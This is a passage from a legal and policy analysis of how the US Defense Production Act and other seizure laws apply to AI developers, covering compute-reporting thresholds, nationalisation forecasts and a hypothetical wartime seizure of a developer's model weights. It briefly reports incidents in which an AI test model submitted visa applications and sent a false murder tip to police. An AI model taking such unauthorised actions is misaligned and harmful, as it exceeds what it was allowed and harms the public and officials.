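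That same day, March 27, Trump told the health secretary to use the Act to make GM accept ventilator orders and put them first. He complained that the contract talks were taking too long. On April 8 the health department announced a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. The first machines reached hospitals that month, and the companies completed the order around the end of August.

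GM already had a partner, a design and a factory when the president issued his order. The order may have sped up the negotiations, since the department had a contract 12 days later, but nobody knows how long they would have taken otherwise. The clearest benefit was probably that the rating required suppliers to put GM's orders ahead of unrated ones, because a ventilator has hundreds of parts and other manufacturers wanted the same components.

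Most other uses followed the same pattern. In April 2020 President Trump authorised officials to use the Act to get masks from 3M. By mid-July CNN reported that the administration had used its powers sparingly while health workers faced shortages. In the second half of the year, by Baker's account, the government used priority ratings 18 times to steer raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. President Biden then used the ratings to help Merck, a drug company, make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. His officials first worked out with the companies what was needed, which Baker calls a "friendly" use of the Act.

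In April 2020 Trump invoked the Act to keep meat-packing plants open while workers were falling ill. Baker doubted that the order was what kept them open, but it raised the question of whether Title I can override health and safety rules. When Congress wants one law to override others, it usually says so explicitly. Baker thought the government might still claim that an emergency law has this effect, and he wanted Congress to settle the matter.

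The pandemic is decent evidence that priority ratings can clear bottlenecks when companies are willing to help. It is much weaker evidence that the government can force an unwilling company to make something, because GM was already trying to make ventilators.

### Orders for things a company does not make

Baker thought the Act clearly lets the government make a company prioritize an existing contract. He was less sure that it can force a company to accept a new one. Section 101 refers to performance "under contracts or orders", which could mean that a contract must already exist. It also lets the president "require acceptance", which suggests that the government can compel a company to take a new contract.

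The second phrase seems stronger, because a company cannot accept an order that it has already accepted. Commerce's rules also require companies to accept every rated order. If the company already sells the product, there is little doubt.

It is less clear whether a company must accept orders for products it does not sell. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act broadly, and when Baker wrote, their websites suggested that companies must accept these orders too. The best argument for this reading is that the Act lets the president compel anyone "capable" of filling an order. A carmaker with idle factories and skilled engineers may be capable of making ventilators even if it has never sold one.

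But Commerce's rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and an agency's website cannot overrule a regulation. The government would have to change the rule or have Commerce direct the company to accept the order. The company could then argue that the Act does not allow such an order. No court decided this question during the pandemic, because officials and companies resolved each case themselves.

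Baker left it to policymakers to decide whether the government should have this power, but he argued that Congress should grant it explicitly if it wants to grant it at all. He also wanted Congress to address liability, because a company making a product for the first time is more likely to make it badly, and he did not think section 707 would protect the company from lawsuits by injured patients. Congress had passed a separate law to protect makers of pandemic supplies, but some companies apparently still held back until Congress confirmed that the law covered respirators.

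Price is another difficulty. Baker thinks nothing in the Act requires a company to accept less than fair market value. That standard is easy enough to apply to chips that a cloud company rents out every day, but a product that nobody has sold before has no market price.

It is also unclear how much a product must differ from what a company already sells before the company can say it does not supply that product. GM could have made that argument about ventilators fairly easily. A software company would find it harder if the government wanted a modified version of the company's existing software.

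## October 2023 to January 2025: compulsory reporting on AI training

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require only information from AI developers. Executive Order 14110 mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make private companies report on how they trained and protected their most powerful models. Compulsory reporting is the lowest of the five degrees of compulsion, but the requirement still started a legal dispute, which no court had settled when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

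### Who had to report, and on what

The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to impose the requirement on two groups. The first was companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. They had to keep the government informed about:

1. their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
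2. who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security surrounded them
3. how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The second group was anyone, including an individual, who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, so the requirement could apply even to a cloud company that trained no models of its own.

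Under section 4.2, Commerce would have learned who held Northmoor's weights and how well the company guarded them. The section did not require companies to hand over the weights themselves, so Commerce could not have run the model.

To count as a dual-use foundation model under the order, a model had to be trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards counted too, so Northmoor could not have escaped the definition by training its model to refuse such requests.

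The clause on red-team tests was weaker than it looked because, at first, a developer that had run no relevant tests had no results to hand over. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, was supposed to write guidance on testing. Until it did, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies still had no common standard to follow when the requirement took effect.

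Another part of section 4.2 covered foreigners who rent American cloud computing to train models. For that part, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. Biden could require the reports from developers without a declared emergency because he used the Defense Production Act.

### The thresholds

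It is hard to know what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. The order therefore used the amount of computing as a rough substitute for danger. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the requirement covered:

- any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication)
- any model whose training used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA, and more than 10^23 operations
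- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and with networking of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines.

The networking condition matters because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. A building full of loosely connected web servers might have plenty of computing power but be little use for training.

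The general threshold was high for its time. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A Biden official reportedly told a briefing that the threshold would not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, so a model trained with as many operations as GPT-3 would have crossed it if its training data had been mostly DNA.

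Morrison Foerster also noted that the order did not say whether a model above the threshold had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model as well. The firm guessed that the order treated every model above the threshold as one. That reading fits biological models poorly, because the definition calls for training on "broad data", and a model trained mostly on DNA may not qualify.

### How many chips, and how long

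Nvidia's H100 was the leading chip for training when Biden signed the order. Morrison Foerster gives its top speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which means that the chip stores each number in 16 binary digits. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Developers rarely use the shortcut in large training runs, and without it the top speed is half as high, about 989.5 trillion. On that basis, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold:

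10^20 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

But the order didn't specify the numerical precision or whether to count sparsity. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the number of chips needed to reach the reporting threshold depends heavily on how the owner counts operations.

| Precision | Sparsity | Operations per second per chip | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | No | 9.895 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
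| 16-bit | Yes | 1.979 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit | No | 1.979 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit | Yes | 3.958 × 10^15 | about 25,300 |

An owner of 60,000 chips could dispute having to report them, even if an official considered them well above the reporting threshold.

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because chips wait for data from one another and some fail. If the cluster achieves 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, a reasonable assumption for a large run, it needs about 29 days.

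A smaller cluster can still train a model that exceeds the reporting threshold. At 16-bit precision without sparsity, and at the same 40 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s would take about 58 days and 10,000 would take about 290. In both cases the developer would have to report the model, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster.

If chips rent for $2 an hour each, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Only a few companies could spend that much on one model in 2023. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000 and takes 100 chips roughly a month, so the biology threshold could apply to a university laboratory.

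A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, much as Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the limits in American export rules. The number of operations is also only loosely related to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

### What section 705 allows

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), section 4.2 of the order "most likely" relied on Title VII of the Act. Commerce later confirmed that it was using section 705.

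That section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain whatever information "may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out these studies and sends companies compulsory surveys about matters such as their staff, finances, suppliers and research.

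If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to comply. The court can punish further refusal as contempt, and the section sets no limit on that punishment. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum fine and prison term as under Title I. A company can usually keep its original records if it supplies a certified copy. Anyone who receives a subpoena has the right to a lawyer.

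Companies that report under section 705 can ask the government to keep their submissions confidential. An official who wilfully leaks them risks a fine and up to a year in prison. But the president can lift the protection by deciding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defence. The section gives neither Congress nor the public a right to see the reports, so a reporting requirement under it mainly informs the executive branch.

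### Did the Act cover AI reporting?

Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether it should encourage them to build more. The department said the government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also argued that foreign adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, so the government had to know whether to invest in defences.

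The first three reasons are fairly close to those for an ordinary industry study. The last is harder to justify because it concerns what an enemy might do with a model rather than what American industry can supply. The Act's broad definition of national defence still gives the argument some basis in the text.

Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, made the fullest case on the other side in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. Mehra conceded that the wording of section 705 is broad but pointed out that the information must serve "the enforcement or administration" of the Act. Mehra read the Act as a means of securing the supply of critical goods, and noted that past presidents had used it for tangible things such as minerals, masks and vaccines. Mehra argued that AI was not scarce, and that the order's concerns about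 bias, ethics and lost jobs had little to do with defence.

The point about scarcity is weak. Title I requires a finding of scarcity in some cases, but section 705 does not. An industry study can be useful because nobody yet knows whether there will be a shortage.

The passages Mehra quotes about bias and jobs come from the order's opening sections, which set out its general aims. Section 4.2 required developers to report on biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and the security of their model weights, but not on bias or employment.

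Mehra also drew on two lines of court decisions. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court looked for a clear link between a president's order and the purposes of the law it relied on. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that a law gives the executive a power of vast importance. Mehra suggested that reporting might be important enough for the doctrine to apply, because compliance could be expensive and state legislatures were debating hundreds of AI bills.

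With its argument about the defence industry, Commerce tried to establish the link that *Reich* requires. The department estimated that companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying with its rule. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of work for one person. The estimate may well be too low, and it leaves out the cost of any delay to a new model, but the true burden would have to be many times greater before a court saw it as a question of vast importance.

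Mehra thought a president could instead lawfully require developers to disclose security weaknesses if the order focused on foreign threats, and could even require them to train their models to counter cyberattacks. An order to retrain a model is at degree 4, far above a reporting requirement, so Mehra seems to have objected less to the amount of compulsion than to its purpose.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the AI requirement "clearly an overreach". The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, doubted that AI was vital to national defence. It noted that no one had yet claimed a prize for an AI that could perform like a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and thought that designing weapons was much further off. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

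The group also feared "a backdoor licensing regime", and this objection had more merit. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to block a model, but Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That is a product regulator's goal, and a company could have quoted the remark in court as evidence that the real purpose was not to study the defence industry.

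On the text alone, the government probably had the better argument for a single survey, which Congress seems to have had in mind in 2003. A requirement to report every quarter for as long as a company trains large models is harder to defend, because it looks more like supervision than a study. Commerce could have answered that an industry changing every few months needs frequent studies.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

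On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified. The government was only sending out its questions at that point, though people often date the first reports to that month. At least some answers had arrived by September 11, 2024, when a Federal Register notice mentioned companies that had completed the survey.

The September proposal would have replaced the survey with a regular schedule. Suppose Northmoor plans to start a run of more than 10^26 operations on September 1. It must email Commerce by April 15, because the April notice covers everything planned up to October 15. If Commerce sends its questions on May 1, Northmoor has 30 days to answer. It then has 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions. Commerce would then know about the run roughly three months before it began.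 But if Northmoor decided on the run in late July, its next notice would not be due until October 15, when the training might already be over.

A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

Commerce also tidied up the thresholds:

- It specified that owners should measure a cluster "without sparsity", which removes two of the four rows in the table above. It still did not specify the precision, so the answer could be about 101,000 H100s or about 50,500.
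- It raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.
- It dropped the condition that the machines must be in a single data centre. Two linked buildings with 60,000 chips each might then count as one cluster.
- It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the usual convention. Without this, a developer could have halved its total.

Biden's order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the proposal applied to any single training run above that amount. A developer that trained one model in several stages might have argued that each stage was a separate run below the limit. Models trained mainly on biological data were to be covered by a separate survey.

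The proposal also listed a fourth topic for the reports, beyond the three in the order, covering any other information about a model's safety or about risks to national security. Commerce attributed this topic to section 4.2, but the order does not include it. A court might have accepted the addition, since section 705 is broad enough to support it, but the fourth topic would have let officials ask about nearly anything.

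*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The comment period closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The winner, Donald Trump, had promised to repeal Biden's order.

Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had not yet finalized the rule it had proposed to carry out the order, and it seems to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposal since. The Congressional Research Service had pointed out in 2023 that any president can revoke an earlier president's order, and that Congress could write the requirement into law if it wanted it to last. Congress did not do so. Section 705 is unchanged, and a later president could use it to send the same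 survey again.

### Did the reports change any decision?

There is no public evidence that the reports changed what companies or the government did. No official has named a release that a company delayed, a contract the Pentagon turned down or a security weakness anyone fixed because of a report.

This is weak evidence that the reports had no effect, because the law kept them confidential. The Congressional Research Service cited one possible effect, the analyst Michael Klare's argument that poor red-team results could deter the Pentagon from buying a company's models. If that happened, the public would probably not have heard about it.

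The effect was probably small, though. The reporting requirement was in force for about a year, and Commerce acknowledged in September 2024 that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the early answers must have been mostly about plans. Commerce also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is surprisingly wide, given that the department had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but Commerce may have kept it vague to protect the companies' answers.

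### What has replaced it

As of early December 2026, no federal law or regulation appears to require developers to report on training as section 4.2 did. The Trump administration has instead relied on voluntary arrangements, and more recently on a demand whose legal basis is unclear.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for government access to models before their release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out using the section on this framework to create a compulsory licence or approval. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory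 Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes the order as broader than Biden's. That seems right about access, because Biden's order asked for reports about a model, while Trump's framework lets officials examine the model itself if the developer agrees.

On September 29, the White House issued a second order and announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

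The tone changed ten days later. Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, and police in Philadelphia had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that they called this process "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

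The task force's statement cites no statute and sets no penalty. It refers to companies' "obligations" and to the memorandum they had agreed with Trump, who has called the accord "morally binding". A court could do little to enforce a moral obligation. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force, and the commission might try to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but that would be a slow and uncertain way to obtain a report.

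Section 705 would have been a firmer basis. Under it, the administration could have sent developers a compulsory survey about incidents, as Commerce did about training in 2024. Commerce was also careful to run its survey under an existing approval from the White House budget office, because people can generally ignore a federal demand for information without penalty if it is covered by the Paperwork Reduction Act but lacks such an approval. A developer could raise the same point to resist the October demand, though one that hopes for government contracts may report anyway.

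The October demand also covers different information. Incident reports describe what a model has already done, while Section 4.2 was supposed to give the government information about what a company was about to train and how well it protected the trained model.

A House bill introduced on June 25, 2026, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). There is no sign that it has passed. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that in late October Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The American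 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and did not discuss any new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The task force has until about February 12, 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

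## 2024 and 2025: scenarios for seizing laboratories and compute

Biden's reporting requirement left AI developers in control of their models. From 2024 onwards, several writers forecast that the American government would take much more control. In their best-known forecasts, the companies mostly give in to government pressure, backed by the possibility of legal compulsion, without soldiers carrying a chief executive out of an office as they did at Montgomery Ward.

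### A merger under government direction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most influential of these forecasts in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can).

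He expected the trigger to be a change of mind in Washington. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close, and then a frightening event would alarm them. For example, a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or Chinese spies might be discovered inside a leading developer.

Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with AI developers might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Developers, cloud companies and the government could form a joint venture, and the developers would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He did not mention the Defense Production Act. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress had not known about the Manhattan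 Project.

The forecast assumes that AI will improve very quickly and that officials will notice in time. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the first assumption needed much more scrutiny. The second has proved only partly correct. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". But by early December 2026 the developers had not merged, and the Trump administration was still relying mainly on an accord and voluntary testing. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so the forecast could still come true.

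### Control without ownership

In August 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis published *Soft Nationalization*, which called the comparison with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive". The group pointed out that the industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding. It expected the government to add controls one after another as its security worries grew, until nobody could say where regulation ended and nationalisation began. It expected full nationalisation only as a last resort.

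The group also argued, in reply to a reader, that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. For example, a government that wants to use Northmoor's model to defend the electricity grid has little reason to take on the company's payroll and debts.

Events up to late 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The accord, the voluntary testing and the October demand for incident reports stop far short of ownership. But almost any new rule would count as a step towards soft nationalisation, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Government control has not grown steadily, because Trump revoked the reporting requirement in January 2025.

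### Taking chips from five developers for a sixth

The Defense Production Act plays a role in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The story follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In February 2027 a staff member gives the president a memo with options up to full nationalisation. Advisers argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president settles for stricter security. By August the White House fears losing its lead. It draws up a plan to use the Act to take data centres from the other American developers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

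In the story, American companies together hold 70 percent of compute, with 20 percent at OpenBrain and 50 percent at its domestic rivals. Moving 30 percentage points to OpenBrain would take three-fifths of the rivals' compute and leave OpenBrain with five times as much as DeepCent.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain shuts down a dangerous model and loses ground to DeepCent. In November 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The scenario presents this as a guess about what might happen and explicitly does not recommend it.

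Title I contains no express power to close a research project or force a company to sell its chips. A directive under the allocation power could perhaps forbid the five companies to train new models, and rated orders could reserve their compute for OpenBrain if its work were part of an approved defence programme. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar route, in which the government could monopolise compute and so in effect ban the largest training runs outside its own project, without literally nationalising any company.

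The president in the story avoids most of the legal difficulty by negotiating first. The companies' leaders agree not to resist in return for concessions, including a place in the project. A deal among five competitors to stop competing would normally violate antitrust law, but Title VII gives companies a defence if they act under an approved voluntary agreement.

The forecast can't be checked yet because its dates are still ahead. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story. At that pace, counting from publication in April 2025, the November 2027 consolidation would fall between about February and December 2028. The story puts full automation of coding in early 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one author expected it in mid-2028, more than a year earlier than his previous estimate.

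The assumption of a single clear leader looks weaker. A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), observes that a few companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it puts OpenBrain's two main rivals only a month behind. If the leading developers are that close, a president who wanted to concentrate compute would have to choose one of them, and the others would have good reason to sue.

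Even the *AI 2027* team does not expect full nationalisation. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by a team member for Astral Codex Ten, says AI companies would probably end up in the same category as uranium miners, which are private but important to national security.

### Seizure laws outside the Act

The Defense Production Act has had no express seizure power since 1953, so a president who wanted to take property would have to rely on another law, and several might apply.

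| Law | When it applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | At any time, for military or nuclear goods whose purchase Congress has authorised | Order the goods, and seize the plant of a company that refuses |
| Industrial mobilisation law | In war, or when war is imminent | Order products or materials, and seize a plant if its owner or operator refuses |
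| Communications Act, section 706 | After the president proclaims a war or threat of war (for radio, also other emergencies) | Close or take over radio stations and wire communication facilities |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | In a declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block or direct dealings in property that a foreigner has an interest in |
| Invention Secrecy Act | When publishing a patent application could harm national security | Keep the invention secret and withhold the patent |
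| Eminent domain | When Congress has authorised the taking | Take property for public use and pay for it |

Section 18 is one of the laws that Truman chose not to use in 1952. Its current text, codified as *Utilization of industry*, lets the government seize "any plant, mine, or other facility" of a company that refuses a compulsory order, fills it late or delivers goods of the wrong quality. The government may then run the plant to produce what it ordered, but must pay rent. State and federal employment laws still apply at the plant.

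The section covers only "articles or materials". A copy of Northmoor's weights on a storage drive might be an article, but time on a running model is a service. If an order will cost more than $25 million, the president must also notify Congress and wait 60 days, counting only time when Congress is in session. A fair price for a leading model's weights would probably exceed that amount, since renting enough compute for one training run at Biden's threshold would have cost about $140 million. The section also lets either chamber veto the order during those 60 days, but the Supreme Court held vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

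The *Industrial mobilization* provision, in the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, sets no price limit, and it neither defines war nor requires Congress to declare one. A president can order anything a company usually produces or can produce. If the company refuses, the president can seize a plant that makes "necessary supplies for the armed forces" or could readily be converted to make them. The government would have to persuade a court that a data centre is a plant and that producing a model is manufacturing. The appeals court in the Montgomery Ward case read "production" almost that broadly, but the Supreme Court vacated its ruling.

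Under both laws, the government rents a plant it seizes but buys the goods it orders. It would eventually have to return a data centre, but it could keep a copy of the model weights, as it keeps ammunition. Northmoor's most important argument would therefore be that weights are not an article, a material or a product. No court appears to have decided whether they are.

Section 706 of the Communications Act descends from the 1912 radio law that Wilson used. Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. This power probably covers a data centre's network connections but not its chips, because the centre's business is computing. A president could use it to cut Northmoor off from its customers, but would not obtain the model by doing so. An owner who rejects the government's offer of compensation receives 75 percent of it and can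 sue for more.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks broader. Its central section, *Presidential authorities*, lets a president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which any foreign country or foreign national has an interest. But a president can confiscate property only if there are armed hostilities or an attack, and only if it belongs to a foreign person, organisation or country that took part.

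*Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, by Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, suggested in 2024 that the law might cover a dangerous model made by an American company if the company trained or ran it on foreign-made chips. The threat might then come in "substantial part" from abroad, as the law requires. But the government would still need a foreign interest in the property, and a Taiwanese factory normally keeps no interest in a chip after selling it. A foreign investor in Northmoor might provide that interest, though the company could answer that a shareholder does not own its files. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, which rejected a broad reading of the same law, makes this theory harder to defend.

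The law is better suited to blocking transactions than to taking property. A president could use it to freeze a hostile investor's shares or stop a foreign customer from renting chips. An exemption for exporting "informational materials" might protect some transfers of model weights, but it does not cover certain exports that other laws already control.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act (*Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*), officials can order that inventions in patent applications be kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists counted 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, including 356 new ones. Each order lasts a year and is renewable, and an order in force during a war continues until a year after the fighting ends. An order could stop Northmoor from publishing a training method for which it had sought a patent. If Northmoor kept the method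 as a trade secret and never applied for a patent, officials would have no application to act on. The Act also does not cover Northmoor's model weights or data centre.

Eminent domain is the government's power to take property for public use, even if the owner objects, in return for just compensation. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to use it. Existing laws let agencies take land and buildings, sometimes within days, because ownership can pass as soon as the government files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price. These laws could cover a data centre building, but they were not written for software. Another law lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission and pay afterwards, but it does not oblige a company to hand over a secret file.

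None of these laws lets a president take ownership of a whole company. Congress could pass a law to buy all of Northmoor's shares, but the president could not do that alone.

### The first day of a war

Suppose that one morning a foreign power fires missiles at American bases in the Pacific, and its hackers cut power to two American states. An AI developer called Northmoor has just trained a model far better than the one it sells. The president wants a copy on the Pentagon's own chips by nightfall, without Northmoor's ban on using it for hacking.

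At 7 a.m. the president telephones Northmoor's chief executive to ask for the company's new model. A request needs no legal authority, and if the company agrees, the Pentagon might have the model the same day. The chief executive offers access to the model on Northmoor's rented chips but refuses to hand over a copy.

At 8 a.m. the Pentagon places two rated orders, one for chips from the cloud company and one for time on Northmoor's existing model. Both companies routinely sell these, so they have little ground to refuse. Because the blackout is a domestic disaster, the orders can set a six-hour deadline. By 2 p.m. the Pentagon should have priority for both.

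At 9 a.m. the president proclaims a state of war under the Communications Act. Officials can now close the network links to Northmoor's cluster, which would stop anyone from sending the weights abroad but would also interrupt the service the Pentagon has just ordered.

At 10 a.m. the Pentagon orders a copy of the new weights. It uses the industrial mobilisation law because an order above $25 million under section 18 would have to wait 60 days. Northmoor refuses at noon. Its lawyers argue that weights are not a product or material, and that the company has never sold them.

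At 1 p.m. the president orders officials to seize the cluster. The building belongs to the cloud company, but the mobilisation law covers a refusal by anyone "owning or operating" a plant, and Northmoor arguably operates part of this one. Section 18 would be weaker here too, since it covers only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused. Officials arrive at 3 p.m., and the cloud company lets them in, mainly to protect its other customers.

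At 3:30 p.m. Northmoor asks a federal judge to stop the copying. *AI 2027* assumes that a leading model in 2027 takes up about 3 terabytes. Copying it at one gigabyte per second would take 50 minutes. Officials who had started at once would finish before 4 p.m., so the judge would have to act within half an hour. Encryption may be Northmoor's best protection. If only its own staff can unlock the files, officials couldn't use the copy until somebody gave them the keys.

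At 8 p.m., assuming they have the keys, the Pentagon's engineers try to start the model. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 38 chips. The Pentagon could easily find that many, although serving thousands of analysts would take far more. The engineers would also need the software that divides the model among the chips and connects it to other tools. This might take a day with Northmoor's help, but nobody outside the company really knows how long it would take without it.

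The model might then refuse to break into the enemy's networks. Government engineers with full access to the weights could probably train away many of those refusals, but they would be doing it during a war and might damage the model's other abilities.

The president would need Congress to authorise any lasting measure, including permanent ownership of the company, and to provide money for a large purchase or for compensation. Congress would also have to restore the draft before the president could conscript engineers. The last general authority to draft people under the Selective Service Act ended in July 1973, although the same Act still allows the seizure of plants.

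### Running a seized developer

Staff would be the biggest obstacle. Aschenbrenner's project depends on researchers who accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. A seizure order can replace a chief executive with an official, but none of the laws above can stop an engineer from resigning. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was reinstated within days. In the October 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after intense protests from employees.

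Security rules could drive out more people. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and some people who worry about AI safety when the Pentagon requires clearances. A real developer with many foreign researchers could lose much of its staff this way.

Staff may lose their bargaining power as AI automates their work. In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's employees can no longer contribute much by June 2027, and removing all the human researchers would slow progress by only half. Aschenbrenner similarly warned that a chief executive might eventually seize control of the government without employees' help. A president who had taken over a developer would also need its staff less as automation advanced.

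Northmoor rents all its chips, so taking its property would not secure the hardware for its next training run. This obstacle is probably shrinking, because leading developers are acquiring more land, buildings and power supplies. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard compares them to traditional heavy industry, which governments know how to redirect.

Copies of the model held elsewhere would matter if the government wanted exclusive control. Northmoor might have backups with a second cloud company, and a business partner might run the model in its own data centre. Officials would have to find each copy and either seize it or order its holder not to use it. The other copies would matter little if the Pentagon only wanted to use the model.

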